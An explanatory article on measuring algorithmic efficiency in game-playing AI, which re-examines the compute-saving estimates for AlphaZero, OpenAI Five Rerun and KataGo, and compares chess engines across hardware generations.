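# Algorithmic efficiency gains in game-playing AI: Go, Dota 2 and chess

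## How efficiency in game-playing programs is measured

Programs that play chess, Go and video games have grown stronger because they run on more and faster chips and because their algorithms make better use of each chip. Researchers who study algorithmic efficiency try to isolate the second cause. Their basic measure is the efficiency factor, which is the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that an older system needed to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute that a newer system needs to reach the same level. A factor of 4 means that the newer system needs a quarter as many operations.

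Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, argued for tracking AI progress by comparing the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Most AI papers report higher scores and ignore compute, but gains in score are hard to compare. A rise from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. A ratio of compute at a fixed score means the same thing in any field. The best-known ratios in games are about 8x, 5x and 50x. How much they reveal about AI algorithms depends on what each compute figure includes and on the level of play chosen for the comparison.

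### The programs

Most of the evidence comes from seven programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from random play, without human games. Later that year, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, trained through a public, distributed effort because training would have taken about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street built KataGo, a Go program designed to learn in much the same way with far less computation. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five attack each other's base, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that still followed the classical design when AlphaZero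 defeated it in 2017.

### How they choose moves and how they learn

The classical design has two parts, a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores each position. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In the 2017 version of Stockfish, the score was a weighted sum of hand-designed features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. The search assumes that each side always picks its best continuation. Alpha-beta pruning saves work by skipping any line that provably cannot affect the choice. For example, if one reply already refutes a candidate move, the engine doesn't need to examine the other replies. With this method, Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General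 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

AlphaZero searched only 80,000 positions per second in chess, but selected them much more carefully. For each position, its neural network outputs a policy, p, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, v, which is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters and no knowledge of chess or Go beyond the rules, and improves through repeated self-play.

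Before each move of a training game, AlphaZero runs a tree search of 800 playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average value found so far beneath that move, and a bonus that is larger for moves the policy favours and shrinks with each visit to the move. When the playout reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, evaluates it once with the network, and averages the new value into every move along the path. After 800 playouts, the number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π. These usually pick much stronger moves than the network's first guess, as *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reported of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero draws its move from π, plays the game to the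 end and records the result, z.

The network then learns from those records. Training adjusts its parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss function penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the policy and the search's choices, and the third penalises large parameters. A better network makes later searches stronger, and those searches produce better training examples for the network.

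OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, but without tree search. A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions per player, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, and most of the map is hidden from each team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that chooses each action directly from what it has observed. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. The network was rewarded for winning and for intermediate signs of success, such as collecting resources. The program played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest.

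### Measuring strength

Most of these comparisons express strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A gap of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. (The 2017 AlphaZero paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten, which would make it 0.62. This looks like a slip, since the AlphaGo Zero paper gives 75% for the same gap.) Only differences in rating carry meaning. Frequent draws also squeeze the scale, so 100 points in top-level chess and 100 points in Go are not quite the same achievement.

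For Dota 2, OpenAI used a similar scale called TrueSkill, on which a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning, as does a gap of about 241 points on the Elo scale. Random play has a TrueSkill of 0, a simple scripted program about 105, and the version of OpenAI's program that beat the world champions 254. The game changed during the project, and the ratings come from matches on its final version. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this puts early versions of the program at a disadvantage, because they had trained on different rules.

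### Measuring compute

Training compute is all the compute used to produce a game-playing program, including the games it plays against itself. Playing compute is what the finished program uses to choose its moves. AlphaZero used far more compute in training than in play. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network, while the finished program played its matches on four. The Go training run comprised 21 million games, or about 2.5 trillion playouts at 150 moves a game and 800 playouts a move. By contrast, people write and tune a classical engine, and nearly all the compute goes into play.

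A program's strength depends on both its training and the computation it uses to choose each move. With the same training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds on four TPUs. A comparison of training compute therefore has to keep the playing conditions equal, although what counts as equal is debatable. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, rated Go programs at 1,600 playouts per move, but Leela Zero's final network had 40 blocks of layers and ELF OpenGo's had 20. Each Leela Zero playout therefore took more computation, which inflated its rating relative to ELF OpenGo's.

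Hernandez and Brown chose training compute because they cared more about which systems are possible to produce than about what it costs to run them. The common unit is the petaflop/s-day: 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Developers do not always publish a total, and there are two ways to estimate one. OpenAI used both in an analysis of well-known AI systems. The more reliable way is to count the additions and multiplications that the network needs for one training example, then multiply by the number of examples, with a factor of three because learning from an example costs about three times as much as evaluating it. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained for five to six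 days on two graphics processors with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s each. At one-third utilisation this gives

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

and counting operations gives 0.0054. Agreement that close is lucky; OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large database of AI models, puts typical utilisation at 30–50% and attaches a 90% range of threefold either way even to its most confident figures.

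An efficiency factor divides one such estimate by another, so the errors can compound. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of three either way and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2), and an apparent fourfold saving might be no saving. Comparisons are more reliable when the same people make both estimates by the same method, because many of the errors cancel.

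Projects also count compute differently. The published total for OpenAI Five covers only the chips that updated the network, about 30% of the cost, and excludes the processors that ran the games and chose the actions. Wu instead counted only self-play, measured in network evaluations, and assumed that the compute per evaluation was proportional to bc² for a network with b blocks and c channels (a measure of width). On that assumption, KataGo's first network, with 6 blocks and 96 channels, used about one twenty-fourth as much compute per evaluation as its last, with 20 blocks and 256 channels. Either method gives a usable ratio if the part left out is a similar share of both runs. The totals also leave out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, so an efficiency factor describes the final training run, not the whole development of the system.

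### Reading the factor from two curves

A graph of playing strength against training compute shows the efficiency factor. Strength is on the vertical axis and compute is on the horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Each program's curve climbs from random play and eventually flattens. A horizontal line at a chosen strength meets the newer program's curve first and the older program's further to the right. The distance between the two crossings gives the factor, so a gap of one full step means 10x.

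The factor is the same at every strength only if the horizontal distance between the curves stays constant, which there is no reason to expect. Wu found that several of KataGo's techniques made little difference early in training but more later. Where the older program's curve flattens, measuring at a slightly higher strength can greatly increase the compute that program needs, which inflates the factor. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet took 90 passes through its training data to reach its final accuracy but had reached 99.6% of that accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, AlexNet would have used almost a third less compute, and any factor measured against it would be almost a third lower. The factor is undefined at strengths the older program never reached.

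The training schedule also affects measured efficiency. Many of the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown tested reached AlexNet's accuracy just when the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. Smoothing the schedule often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Game programs use such cuts too, and AlphaZero's learning rate fell three times during training.

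A training run can reach a given skill level faster without being more efficient. In smaller experiments on Dota 2, Berner and colleagues computed a "speedup" at four TrueSkill levels by dividing the number of network versions a baseline run went through before reaching the level by the number for a modified run. Processing eight times as much data per update gave a speedup of about 2.5 at the highest of the four levels, and less at lower ones, but each update also took about eight times the compute. The modified run therefore reached the highest level sooner but used roughly three times as much compute, which gives an efficiency factor of about 0.3.

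To compare gains that took different lengths of time, researchers convert the factor f over a period t into a doubling time:

T = t / log₂(f)

A fourfold saving is two doublings, so if it took two years, the doubling time is 12 months. The formula assumes a steady rate of improvement, but comparing only two systems cannot show whether the rate was steady. Short periods make the result look dramatic. The same fourfold saving over two months would give a doubling time of one month. Hernandez and Brown therefore warn that their rates for Go and Dota 2, which reflect short stretches of work mostly by single research groups, belong to a different regime from the rates for image recognition and translation.

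## Training runs compared: AlphaZero, OpenAI Five Rerun and KataGo

### AlphaZero and the 8x estimate

Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go with about an eighth of the training compute. They started from OpenAI's analysis of well-known AI systems, in which AlphaGo Zero's total was 4.4 times AlphaZero's. AlphaZero had also drawn level before its training ended, after 390,000 of 700,000 steps, so they scaled the ratio up:

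4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

Spread over one year, this gives a doubling time of four months. The year runs roughly from the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017 to the final AlphaZero paper of December 2018. But DeepMind had released a preprint of the AlphaZero paper only seven weeks after AlphaGo Zero.

The 4.4 is the weak point because it is a ratio of two rough estimates for which OpenAI showed no calculation. It is also unclear which training run OpenAI counted, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. Silver and colleagues describe a three-day run with a 20-block network, then a new 40-day run with a 40-block network, which produced a stronger player. DeepMind compared AlphaZero only with the three-day version, so a fair efficiency factor should use the compute of that run.

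A recount from DeepMind's published figures suggests that OpenAI used the other one. The arithmetic below is original, not a published estimate. Nearly all the compute goes into self-play, so the total is approximately

games × moves per game × playouts per move × operations per evaluation

A 20-block network with 256 channels needs about 17 billion operations to evaluate one Go position, and a 40-block network needs twice that. The table assumes 150 moves a game, and 1,600 playouts a move in both AlphaGo Zero runs. Updating the network would add less than 1% to the total compute.

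| Training run | Games | Playouts per move | Blocks | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 20 | 230 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 | 2,700 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint (34 hours) | 21 million | 800 | 20 | 500 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 paper (13 days) | 140 million | 800 | 20 | 3,300 |

The number of moves is a guess, but it hardly affects the ratios. An outside estimate, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), assumed 211 moves, which would raise every total by about 40%. It estimated that the 40-day run cost $35 million and the three-day run $3 million, a ratio of about 12, the same as in the table.

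OpenAI reported that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1,740 petaflop/s-days. The recount for the 40-day run is 1.6 times that figure, well within OpenAI's margin of error, while the recount for the three-day run is less than a seventh of it. Dividing 1,740 by 4.4 gives about 400 petaflop/s-days for AlphaZero, close to the 500 from the preprint's game count. OpenAI therefore probably got 4.4 by dividing the compute of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run by that of the preprint's AlphaZero, though it never specified which run it used.

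If the inference is right, the 8x combines the cost of one AlphaGo Zero with the skill of a weaker one. AlphaZero would have had to match the 40-day version to earn that factor, and in the preprint Silver and colleagues wrote that they did not try to reproduce training on that scale. Using the three-day run instead gives

(230 / 500) × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 0.8

AlphaGo Zero also played 400 test games after every 1,000 training steps to check whether the new network was better than the old one. AlphaZero dropped this check. Counting those games adds about 6% to AlphaGo Zero's total and raises the factor to 0.9, which, given the uncertainty, means no measurable saving.

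The final AlphaZero paper makes the comparison look worse. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the Go run had grown from 21 million games to 140 million and from 34 hours to 13 days, and asked if this was a typo. It probably wasn't, because other details changed too. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 8 hours and 165,000 steps. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports 30 hours and 74,000 steps. DeepMind (2018) repeated the 13 days and the 30 hours in its announcement. The longer run added little visible strength. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero in 61% of games, against 60 out of 100 in the preprint, though the time limits differed. If the 390,000-step crossing comes from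 this longer run, AlphaZero needed about eight times more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

That would not be a failure by DeepMind, because it was trying to make AlphaZero general. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each position into eight training examples. Chess and shogi lack that symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it. Silver and colleagues present the 61% as evidence that a general method can match the performance of one that had eight times as much data from each game.

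### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The 5x figure for Dota 2 is better documented. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute when it beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch using the final versions of the game and the code. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much. Berner and colleagues ran both programs and counted operations the same way for each. Given their error ranges, the factor could be between 4.6 and 5.7.

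Both totals leave out self-play. The OpenAI Five total also omits any training before the team last started afresh, so Berner and colleagues advise taking it with "a large grain of salt".

Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a lead of nearly 700 Elo points. It must have reached OpenAI Five's level before it had used 150 petaflop/s-days, so the reduction in compute at equal skill is more than fivefold. It is harder to judge how much of that reduction came from better algorithms.

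Much of the first run's compute went into adapting to changes in the game and the program. Valve, the game's developer, kept releasing new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI kept adding to what the program could observe and do. Training again from scratch after each change would have taken too much compute, so the team developed "surgery", a set of techniques for altering a trained network while preserving its skill. To widen a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights but set the outgoing weights to zero. The new units have no effect at first, so the program plays exactly as before, and further training gradually puts them to use. One operation in August 2018 enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million.

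OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. Berner and colleagues calculate that the project would have taken 40 months if OpenAI had retrained for two months after each of twenty changes. The drawback of surgery was that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

Rerun avoided all these interruptions. It also started with the network design, observations and training settings that the team had developed during the first run. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have trained Rerun without those lessons. The 5x therefore measures how much less compute it took to repeat the project than to do it the first time. Some of the difference comes from ordinary algorithmic progress, such as better settings and a better description of the game for the network, and some comes only from the absence of new game versions. Hernandez and Brown concede that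 they cannot say how much comes from the latter.

Hindsight still saves compute for anyone who wants to train the same program again. A team with OpenAI's final code in the summer of 2019 could have trained a champion-level Dota 2 player with a fifth of the original compute. A team starting on an unfamiliar game would have to run its own experiments to learn what works, and the 5x reduction is little evidence of whether those experiments were requiring less compute over time.

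A related problem is that the doubling time for Dota 2 depends on the interval used. Hernandez and Brown put Rerun two months after the championship match, which gives a doubling time of 25 days. OpenAI's web summary of their paper gives the gap as three months, which would make it 39 days. But the improvements that Rerun inherited had accumulated over the whole project. Measured from the first run, in June 2018, the same fivefold saving took just over a year, and the doubling time is more than five months.

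### KataGo against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

KataGo provides the best evidence of the three, because Wu could play it against the older programs and also measured what individual techniques contributed. The main comparison is with Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (2019), whose public code, trained models and self-play games made both the matches and the compute estimate possible.

ELF trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo used an average of about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, so ELF used about 53 times as much GPU time.

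Better engineering could explain part of the gap in GPU-years, so Wu also compared the number of self-play evaluations, weighted by bc². For ELF, Wu multiplied the average game length by 1,600 playouts per move, then subtracted 20% for positions the program had already evaluated. For KataGo, Wu treated every evaluation as if it were on a full-sized board, which overstates KataGo's computation because at least half of the training games used smaller boards. The factor was again about 50.

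KataGo was also the stronger player at the end. It won 239 of 400 games when both programs had 1,600 playouts per move, which implies a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo points. Their final networks were the same size, so equal playouts meant roughly equal computation. KataGo won by slightly more in two further matches with equal time on one graphics processor, taking 246 and 254 of 400 games.

The 50x figure applies only at ELF's final strength. KataGo reached the level of a strong professional after 1.75 days. After 7.5 days it was superhuman but still about 330 Elo points below ELF. The remaining 11.5 days, 60% of the training time, added about 400 points and put it 76 points above ELF. A lower target would have sharply reduced the compute KataGo needed, but Wu's graph has only one point for ELF, so it doesn't show how much less ELF would have needed.

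Against Leela Zero, the factor was about 10. Wu calls this comparison conservative, because most of the known distortions favour Leela Zero:

- Its final network had twice as many blocks as KataGo's, which inflated its rating.
- It trained over several years. A slow run wastes less effort than one that spreads the work over thousands of chips for two weeks.
- It learned partly from games by ELF's stronger networks, and Wu did not count the cost of producing them.

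Bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, which biases the comparison in KataGo's favor and helps explain why KataGo's advantage looks larger at lower levels of play. Wu interpolated some of Leela Zero's compute figures because part of its training data was no longer online.

The choice of baseline therefore changes the result fivefold. Both older programs follow DeepMind's published method, so the 50x may partly reflect ELF's heavy use of compute, not only KataGo's efficiency. Neither figure is a direct comparison with AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

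### Where KataGo's saving came from

Wu tested which techniques mattered by running ablations, repeating the training with one component removed each time. Each ablation lasted about two days. At that point in its own training, the main run had a rating of 1,329 on a scale specific to this experiment. The factor for each technique is how many times as long training takes to reach a given rating without it.

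| Technique | What it does | Rating without it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | Gives most moves a quick search and a random quarter of them a full one | 1,242 | 1.37x |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the failures from the training data | 1,276 | 1.25x |
| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board when judging each point | 1,153 | 1.60x |
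| Auxiliary policy targets | Trains the network to predict the opponent's reply as well | 1,255 | 1.30x |
| Ownership and score targets | Trains the network to predict who will own each point, and the final score | 1,139 | 1.65x |
| Go-specific features | Supplies facts about the position, such as which stones a ladder would capture, and ends games sooner | 1,168 | 1.55x |

Playout cap randomization addresses a conflict between training the network's value and policy outputs. The value output learns from the game's result, a single noisy data point per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output learns from the search at each move, and improves only if the search is deep enough to find a better move than the network's initial choice. AlphaZero used a fixed 800 playouts per move. For most of its training, KataGo searched up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of moves and up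 to 200 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with a full search. The average limit was 400 per move, so KataGo could play about two and a half times as many games as with full searches throughout. Training with randomized caps was also faster than in runs with fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 600.

Forced playouts deal with good moves that look bad at first. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy so that the search will sometimes try unlikely moves, but one poor early evaluation can make it abandon a move too soon. KataGo guarantees each move it tries a minimum number of playouts,

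n = √(2 × P × N)

where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of playouts so far. With 1,000 playouts, a move with a 2% probability gets at least six. Most such moves really are bad, and a network that learned from the raw counts would learn to suggest them. KataGo therefore subtracts the extra playouts before training, unless the move turned out to be good.

The largest factor comes from ownership and score targets. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, and learns only that it lost, the network has to work out from many such games where the mistake was. A prediction for every point shows the error directly. Wu suggests that, in general, when an outcome is built up from smaller events, training a network to predict those events should help. Global pooling addresses a different limitation. The network's ordinary layers combine information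 from neighbouring points, so information about distant parts of the board spreads slowly. The pooling layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

Four of the six techniques don't depend on Go, and their factors multiply to about 3.6. The other two, the ownership and score targets and the Go-specific features, multiply to about 2.6. All six multiply to 9.1, so the ablations don't account for the remaining factor of 5.5 in the 50x gain over ELF.

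Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs stopped. Multiplying the factors is also a rough method, because a technique may help more or less depending on which others are used.

Another likely contributor is that KataGo started with a small network, which takes less compute to run, and enlarged it three times. Every ablation run did the same, so the table can't show this saving. By Wu's measure, playing all 4.2 million training games with the final network would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute. That still leaves a factor of about three to explain. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation, but did not have the thousands of processors needed to rerun ELF or AlphaZero and check.

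## Chess engines compared across hardware and decades

Chess comparisons mostly hold playing compute fixed, so they measure how well a finished engine uses a given amount of computation, whereas the figures for Go and Dota 2 compare training compute. The rating list CCRL, for example, adjusts its time limits to match the speed of one reference processor (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). The results don't account for the work or computation used to write, tune or train an engine. Chess has the advantage that engines from several decades still run and can play each other.

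### Christiano's two tests

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments on engines from very different years:

- Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little compute the new engine needs to match it.
- Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to match it.

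Each test gives an efficiency factor for the compute used during play. Christiano used hypothetical factors of 100 for the first test and 10,000 for the second as examples.

The two tests give different answers because programmers tune engines to the computers they have. An engine written for slow machines may gain little from a thousandfold increase in speed, because nobody tested it at the search depths that speed allows. A modern engine may rely on techniques that help only in deep searches. The first test therefore measures improvement at the old engine's task, and understates it if programmers have stopped tuning engines for slow machines. The second test also counts the new engine's adaptation to faster hardware.

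### A modern engine on old hardware

A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Hippke had already run a version of the first test on Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation function. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and older engines, which put the results on a common rating scale. Hippke limited the number of positions each engine could search, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have searched that many.

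Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on a modern PC under tournament conditions, and would have been rated about 3,000 on a 1997 PC. On a 486 processor from 1994, it would have reached 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that the software gain equaled roughly ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gain was smaller on the slowest machines, which have too little compute for any algorithm to do much.

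Hippke reran the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and moved the date for reaching Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The published numbers fit the earlier date better. At the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke assumed, a rating of 2,977 required about 6,100 positions per second, and Hippke's own benchmarks put a 1995 Pentium at 6,200. Both versions of the experiment gave the engine more memory than such a machine would have had.

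The rerun also shows how the value of extra compute changes with strength. Each row in this table has a quarter of the compute of the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The engine loses 34 points from the first fourfold cut and 536 from the last. Draws partly explain the difference because they narrow the rating gaps between very strong engines.

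This makes it hard to convert Elo into compute. If each doubling of compute adds s points, a gain of d points is worth a factor of

f = 2^(d/s)

A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo points, so a 100-point gain is equivalent to 2^(100/70), or about 2.7x, the compute. In Hippke's data, though, the top 97 points took a 16-fold increase in compute. At the bottom, one doubling added 335 points, so 100 points took only about 1.2x the compute. The curve also depends on the engine. Houdini 3, from 2013, kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about 1 million.

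### An old engine on modern hardware

Hippke took up Christiano's second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), starting with two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 13, which implies a doubling time of 19 months. In the reverse test, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while searching about one twenty-seventh as many positions, though in only ten games. The two tests nearly agree over this short period.

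These matches can also be used to check ratings. On the CCRL list, which pits many different engines against each other, the two versions were 379 points apart. At 70 points per doubling, that implies 43x, reasonably close to the measured 32x. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which play each version against earlier ones, the gap was 631 points, which would imply more than 500x. Versions of one engine share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a small improvement can decide games between them that it wouldn't decide against a different engine. Matching the engines by adjusting their thinking time avoids this problem because it doesn't require a conversion from Elo.

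Hippke chose Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, as the older opponent. Stockfish 13 won all of the first 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was very large. Hippke then played 1,911 more games on a rented server, with each engine searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it 941 ± 63 Elo points behind.

That result gives Rebel a rating of 2,689 on modern hardware, up from 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 13 on a modern PC was rated 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium. Faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, or 23%, and Hippke credited the other 77% to software.

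Hippke wondered why about 200 times as much compute had added only 274 points. The 200x may be wrong, because it is based on Rebel searching 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium. The 2,415 rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays at tournament time limits, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. At about three minutes per move, Rebel would have searched only 500 positions per second. If it searched 6,200 per second, the speed Hippke lists for Stockfish 8 on a slower Pentium, compute increased about 16x, and the gain was close to the usual 70 points per doubling.

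The two tests give different estimates for Rebel. Stockfish 13 matched it while searching 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million, a factor of 800. Hippke did not give Rebel enough compute to match Stockfish at full speed. If each doubling of compute added 70 points, Rebel would need about 11,000 times as much to close the 941-point gap, and diminishing returns would raise that further.

A match between two other engines produced a factor even larger than 800. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a discussion on the forum TalkChess, a poster shared the result of a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, and a development version of Stockfish from April 2020. Both ran on one core of a 2020 computer. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost heavily, so the factor was above 1,000 in 15 years, a doubling time of less than 18 months. This is hard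 to reconcile with Hippke's 800x, because Fruit is about a decade newer than Rebel and should have been harder to beat. Different time limits and Hippke's use of positions instead of time may explain some of the discrepancy.

One participant, Chris Whittington, objected that much of this progress depends on large memories and fast processors that earlier programmers lacked. Another replied that the 2020 Stockfish would run well in 512 MB, and that good PCs had 2 GB in 2005. That answers the objection about memory for 2005, but not for the 1980s. Hippke found that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. His matches did not use endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with few pieces left. These tables add about 50 points, but the largest take up 140 terabytes.

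### Dividing progress between hardware and software

Before these experiments, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the effects of hardware and software using historical ratings. She took a field's total progress, estimated the share that faster hardware alone would have produced, and credited the rest to software.

The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. To estimate how much of this came from hardware, Grace used several sources, including 1970s experiments in which Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other at different search depths. Each extra level of depth added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Searching one level deeper took about six times the speed, so up to that rating, each doubling of speed added about 77 points. Other evidence suggested 60 points or fewer per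 doubling for modern engines. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half of all progress, but called the estimates very noisy.

The noise arises partly because new hardware and software often arrive together. In 2008, the top rating on the Swedish list jumped by what AI Impacts counts as four years of normal progress. The association that runs the list had just moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which added 120 points to the average program's rating. At the same time, a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

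For Go, Grace used tests in which programs played with different numbers of playouts. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of games against a copy of itself with half the compute, a gap of roughly 100 rating points. Further doublings helped less. The best programs had improved by about one handicap stone per year, and hardware again seemed to explain about half of that improvement. All of these programs predate AlphaGo.

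In the six fields she studied, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. She warned that many such estimates are optimistic because researchers tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than others because developers aim for them, and chess ratings are an extreme example of an easy measure.

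*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go and three other fields to computing power, and finds that steady gains in performance require exponential growth in compute. Hippke's 23% for chess is much lower, but these shares depend on the period and the method. In Hippke's matches, hardware explained about half of the gain over eight years and less than a quarter over 25, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last. Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage describes hardware's contribution well.

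### How neural networks moved the cost to training

In 2020, Stockfish 12 began evaluating positions with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a technique programmers had introduced for shogi in 2018 (*PAWN*, 2026). Most moves change only one or two pieces, so the engine keeps the network's first-layer totals in memory and adjusts them for those pieces instead of recalculating everything. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 16.1 (2024) removed the last of the hand-written evaluation.

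A match on equal hardware doesn't measure the compute used to train an engine's network. The Stockfish team trained the network in Stockfish 19 (September 2026) on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. A large Leela network needs about 8 billion operations per evaluation, so scoring 100 billion positions once would take on the order of ten petaflop/s-days. Creating the positions and training Leela took additional compute.

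Christiano had asked entrants to exclude learned knowledge if producing it took more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded. Stockfish 8 and the version that beat Fruit had no neural network, although their developers tuned them using many test games. Stockfish 13 had one, so Hippke's factors of 32 and 800 include compute savings in play that required additional compute for training.

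Like AlphaZero's, Leela's networks output a policy as well as a value, and they can play well without any search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested networks with the transformer design used in language models. Without search, their small network was rated 2,105, compared with 1,620 for AlphaZero's, and it used about an eighth of the computation per move. This reduction is unrelated to the 8x estimate for AlphaZero in Go, which concerns training.

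Monroe and Chalmers' large network slightly outperformed an earlier grandmaster-level transformer while using one thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from picking a move in one evaluation. The earlier model evaluates the position after every legal move, which they count as 20 evaluations. Per evaluation, their network uses only about 1.7 times less computation.

The large network can choose a move in one step because it learned from games in which an older Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) also describes a later Leela network as an imitation of recorded searches. The large network's training set had 500 million games of about 200 positions each. By a rough calculation from these figures, generating the games took several thousand petaflop/s-days, while training the network on them took about ten. The games had already been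 played for another purpose, but the network needed them to learn to play without search.

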